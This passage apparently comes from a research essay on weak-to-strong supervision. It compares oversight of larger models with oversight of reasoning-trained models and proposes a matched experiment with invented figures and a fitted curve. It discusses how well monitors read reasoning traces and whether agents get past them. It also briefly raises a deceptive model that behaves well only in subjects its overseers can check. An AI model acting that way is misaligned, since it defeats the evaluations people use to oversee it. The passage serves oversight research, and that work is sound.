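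The two studies can both be right, because people and models find different questions hard. The number of steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. Human difficulty is the natural measure for oversight, since people can label only what they can solve. But the questions people find easy may include many that models find hard, so a model trained on them gets some practice with questions that are hard for it. Hase and colleagues' results may therefore be too optimistic about tasks that are hard for both. Kordi and colleagues also fine-tuned every parameter of models that had already learned to follow instructions. Those models probably had less unused ability for fine-tuning to bring out and more existing ability to lose.

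Evidence from reinforcement learning is divided. In Kordi and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy tasks alone could beat training on all tasks, while Pikus and colleagues (2025) got the best results from the hardest examples. Sun's team used human judgements of difficulty, and Pikus's team used a model's. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model also learns nothing from problems it always solves, so problems that are easy for the model are poor training data. Kordi and colleagues' own seven models had ordinary instruction training, so their results do not show whether a reasoning model generalises over a wider range.

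Lessons from training on easy problems with correct labels do not always apply to training on weak labels. Hase's *Scalable Reward Learning* cites theoretical work in which stopping training early is very important when a weak teacher supplies the labels. When the labels are correct but the problems are easy, stopping early is unimportant, provided that other settings keep the model from overfitting. It matters less in this case because correct labels contain no errors for the student to copy.

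Ansh suggests relying on transfer between subjects instead of between levels of difficulty. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as AI safety research, but people are better at checking it. Developers could supervise a model carefully in cryptography and hope that its good work carries over to safety research. They could test the model they plan to use instead of a weaker stand-in. But a deceptive model might detect which subjects they can check and behave well only in those.

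### A matched comparison, step by step

None of these proxies isolates the source of a capability gap. A matched comparison would, and it could take six steps.

1. Take a small model without reasoning training as the supervisor, and teach it to mark answers right or wrong using problems with known solutions.
2. Train a copy of the same small model with RLVR. This is the reasoning model. For the scale model, take a larger member of the same family that has had no RLVR.
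3. Choose the size of the larger model and the length of the RLVR run so that both strong models solve the same share of a separate set of problems.
4. Have both strong models answer the same new problems and write out their working. The supervisor marks every answer without seeing the working, then marks every answer again with the working in view.
5. Train copies of each strong model on each set of marks. Train another copy of each on the true marks to find its ceiling.
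6. Calculate the false acceptance rate from the supervisor's marks, and PGR from the scores of the trained models.

The supervisor has to be weak enough to leave a real gap but capable enough to read a solution. As Ansh observes, a model at the level of GPT-2 can supply labels for GPT-4 but is far too weak to take part in methods like debate. Both models' wrong answers also need to come from equally difficult problems, or the supervisor might catch more of one model's mistakes just because that model failed on easier questions.

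In this invented example, there are 1,000 problems. The supervisor can solve half of them, and each strong model solves 70 percent, so each model gives 300 wrong answers. Training on the true marks would raise either model to 80 percent.

| Supervisor sees | Strong model | Wrong answers accepted | Score after training on the marks | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Scale | 120 (40%) | 71% | 0.70 |
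| Answers only | Reasoning | 165 (55%) | 68% | 0.60 |
| Answers and traces | Scale | 111 (37%) | 72% | 0.73 |
| Answers and traces | Reasoning | 66 (22%) | 77% | 0.90 |

The supervisor does better with the scale model when it sees only answers, but better with the reasoning model when it can read the traces. This could happen if the scale model's mistakes come from not knowing facts that the supervisor doesn't know either, while the reasoning model's mistakes are visible in its steps. Researchers who tested only one of these conditions and assumed the result carried over would get the ranking wrong for the other.

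Training on marks made without traces also lowered the reasoning model's score from 70 to 68 percent, a drop that its PGR of 0.60 doesn't show. Researchers should therefore report each model's score before and after training.

With 300 wrong answers per model, chance would rarely produce a difference of 15 percentage points in false acceptance. But two models can differ for many reasons unrelated to scale or reasoning, such as a tendency to sound certain, so the experiment would need several matched pairs. These should preferably come from different families, because results can depend on the family. In Rahman and colleagues' results, Qwen models kept improving in maths with a faulty answer key that made Llama models worse.

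Researchers could use the same pairs to test whether methods carry over. They could search for the best training method on the scale gap, try it unchanged on the reasoning gap, and then do the reverse. Wen and colleagues have released the code and data for their automated search, so the experiment would mainly require new models and computing time.

### Predicting one gap from the other

A matched comparison covers only one gap size. Two kinds of gap could give the same result at that size but very different results when the strong models are further ahead. A stricter test would measure supervision across many scale gaps, fit a curve, and use it to predict the results across reasoning gaps.

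One simple curve for the false acceptance rate f is

log(f / (1 − f)) = a + b · gap

where the gap is the difference in accuracy between the strong model and the supervisor, in percentage points. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experiments on scale gaps alone give a = −1.4 and b = 0.06. The curve predicts that the supervisor will accept 31 percent of wrong answers at a gap of 10 points, 45 percent at 20 and 60 percent at 30.

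Researchers would write down these predictions before testing reasoning models, and would save several versions from a single RLVR run to get gaps of different sizes. They would also leave out some of the scale gaps when fitting the curve. If the curve predicts results for those gaps to within 5 points on average, and does equally well for the reasoning gaps, then knowing the source of a gap improves the prediction little once its size is known.

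Suppose the supervisor instead accepts 60 percent of wrong answers at a reasoning gap of 20 points, making that gap as hard to supervise as a scale gap of 30 points. If the same conversion works at every size, researchers can keep using scale gaps and correct for the difference. If reasoning gaps follow a steeper curve, results from small gaps will understate the risk at large ones, and no fixed correction will work.

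*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, suggests that whether results carry over may depend on whether the monitor can read the agent's reasoning traces. Without traces, the ratio between the two models' general capability seems to predict whether the agent gets past the monitor, but access to traces helps the monitor much more against one agent than another. A single curve based on that ratio might therefore work when the supervisor sees only answers and fail when it reads the reasoning. Researchers should fit the two conditions separately.

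### Why a fair match is hard to find

A larger ordinary model will usually know more facts than a small reasoning model with the same maths score, and the two may also differ within mathematics. RLVR mostly raises the chance of success on a single attempt, so an ordinary model that matches a reasoning model on one attempt may be well ahead when each gets a hundred attempts. The ordinary model would then have more unused ability for weak labels to bring out. Researchers could match the models first on single-attempt scores and then on many-attempt scores, and check whether the conclusion changes.

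Matching models on accuracy also doesn't ensure that their reasoning traces are equally readable. Of Xiong and colleagues' two models, the smaller tended to produce more monitorable traces as it improved at maths, while the larger tended to produce less monitorable ones. The benefit of showing traces could therefore depend on which reasoning model the experimenters chose.

Released models rarely fit only one side of the comparison, because developers of leading models use both large-scale pretraining and extensive reinforcement learning. Even a base model's pretraining data may include reasoning traces. Researchers can best avoid these problems by doing the RLVR themselves, starting from an open model whose training data they can inspect, but few can afford to do this with models close in size to the largest ones.

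Distillation further blurs the distinction between scale gaps and training gaps. The smaller of Xiong and colleagues' two models, for example, learned to reason from traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Some of its ability comes from that larger model, so using it as the strong model would mix the effects of scale and reasoning training. Using it as the supervisor would cause a different problem, because it already has much of the training that only the strong model is supposed to have.

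Outside researchers also have trouble getting the traces. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls and information that AI companies provide, OpenAI's reasoning models return summaries and a count of the hidden tokens, but not the original text. Anthropic can return thinking text in full or as a summary, but some of its most capable models omit it by default. A summary is a poor substitute in this experiment because it could leave out the faulty step that a supervisor needed to see, or make a confusing trace clear. The result would then depend partly on the model that wrote the summary. For now, open models are the practical choice for the half of the comparison that uses traces, but the half that uses only answers can include the leading commercial models.
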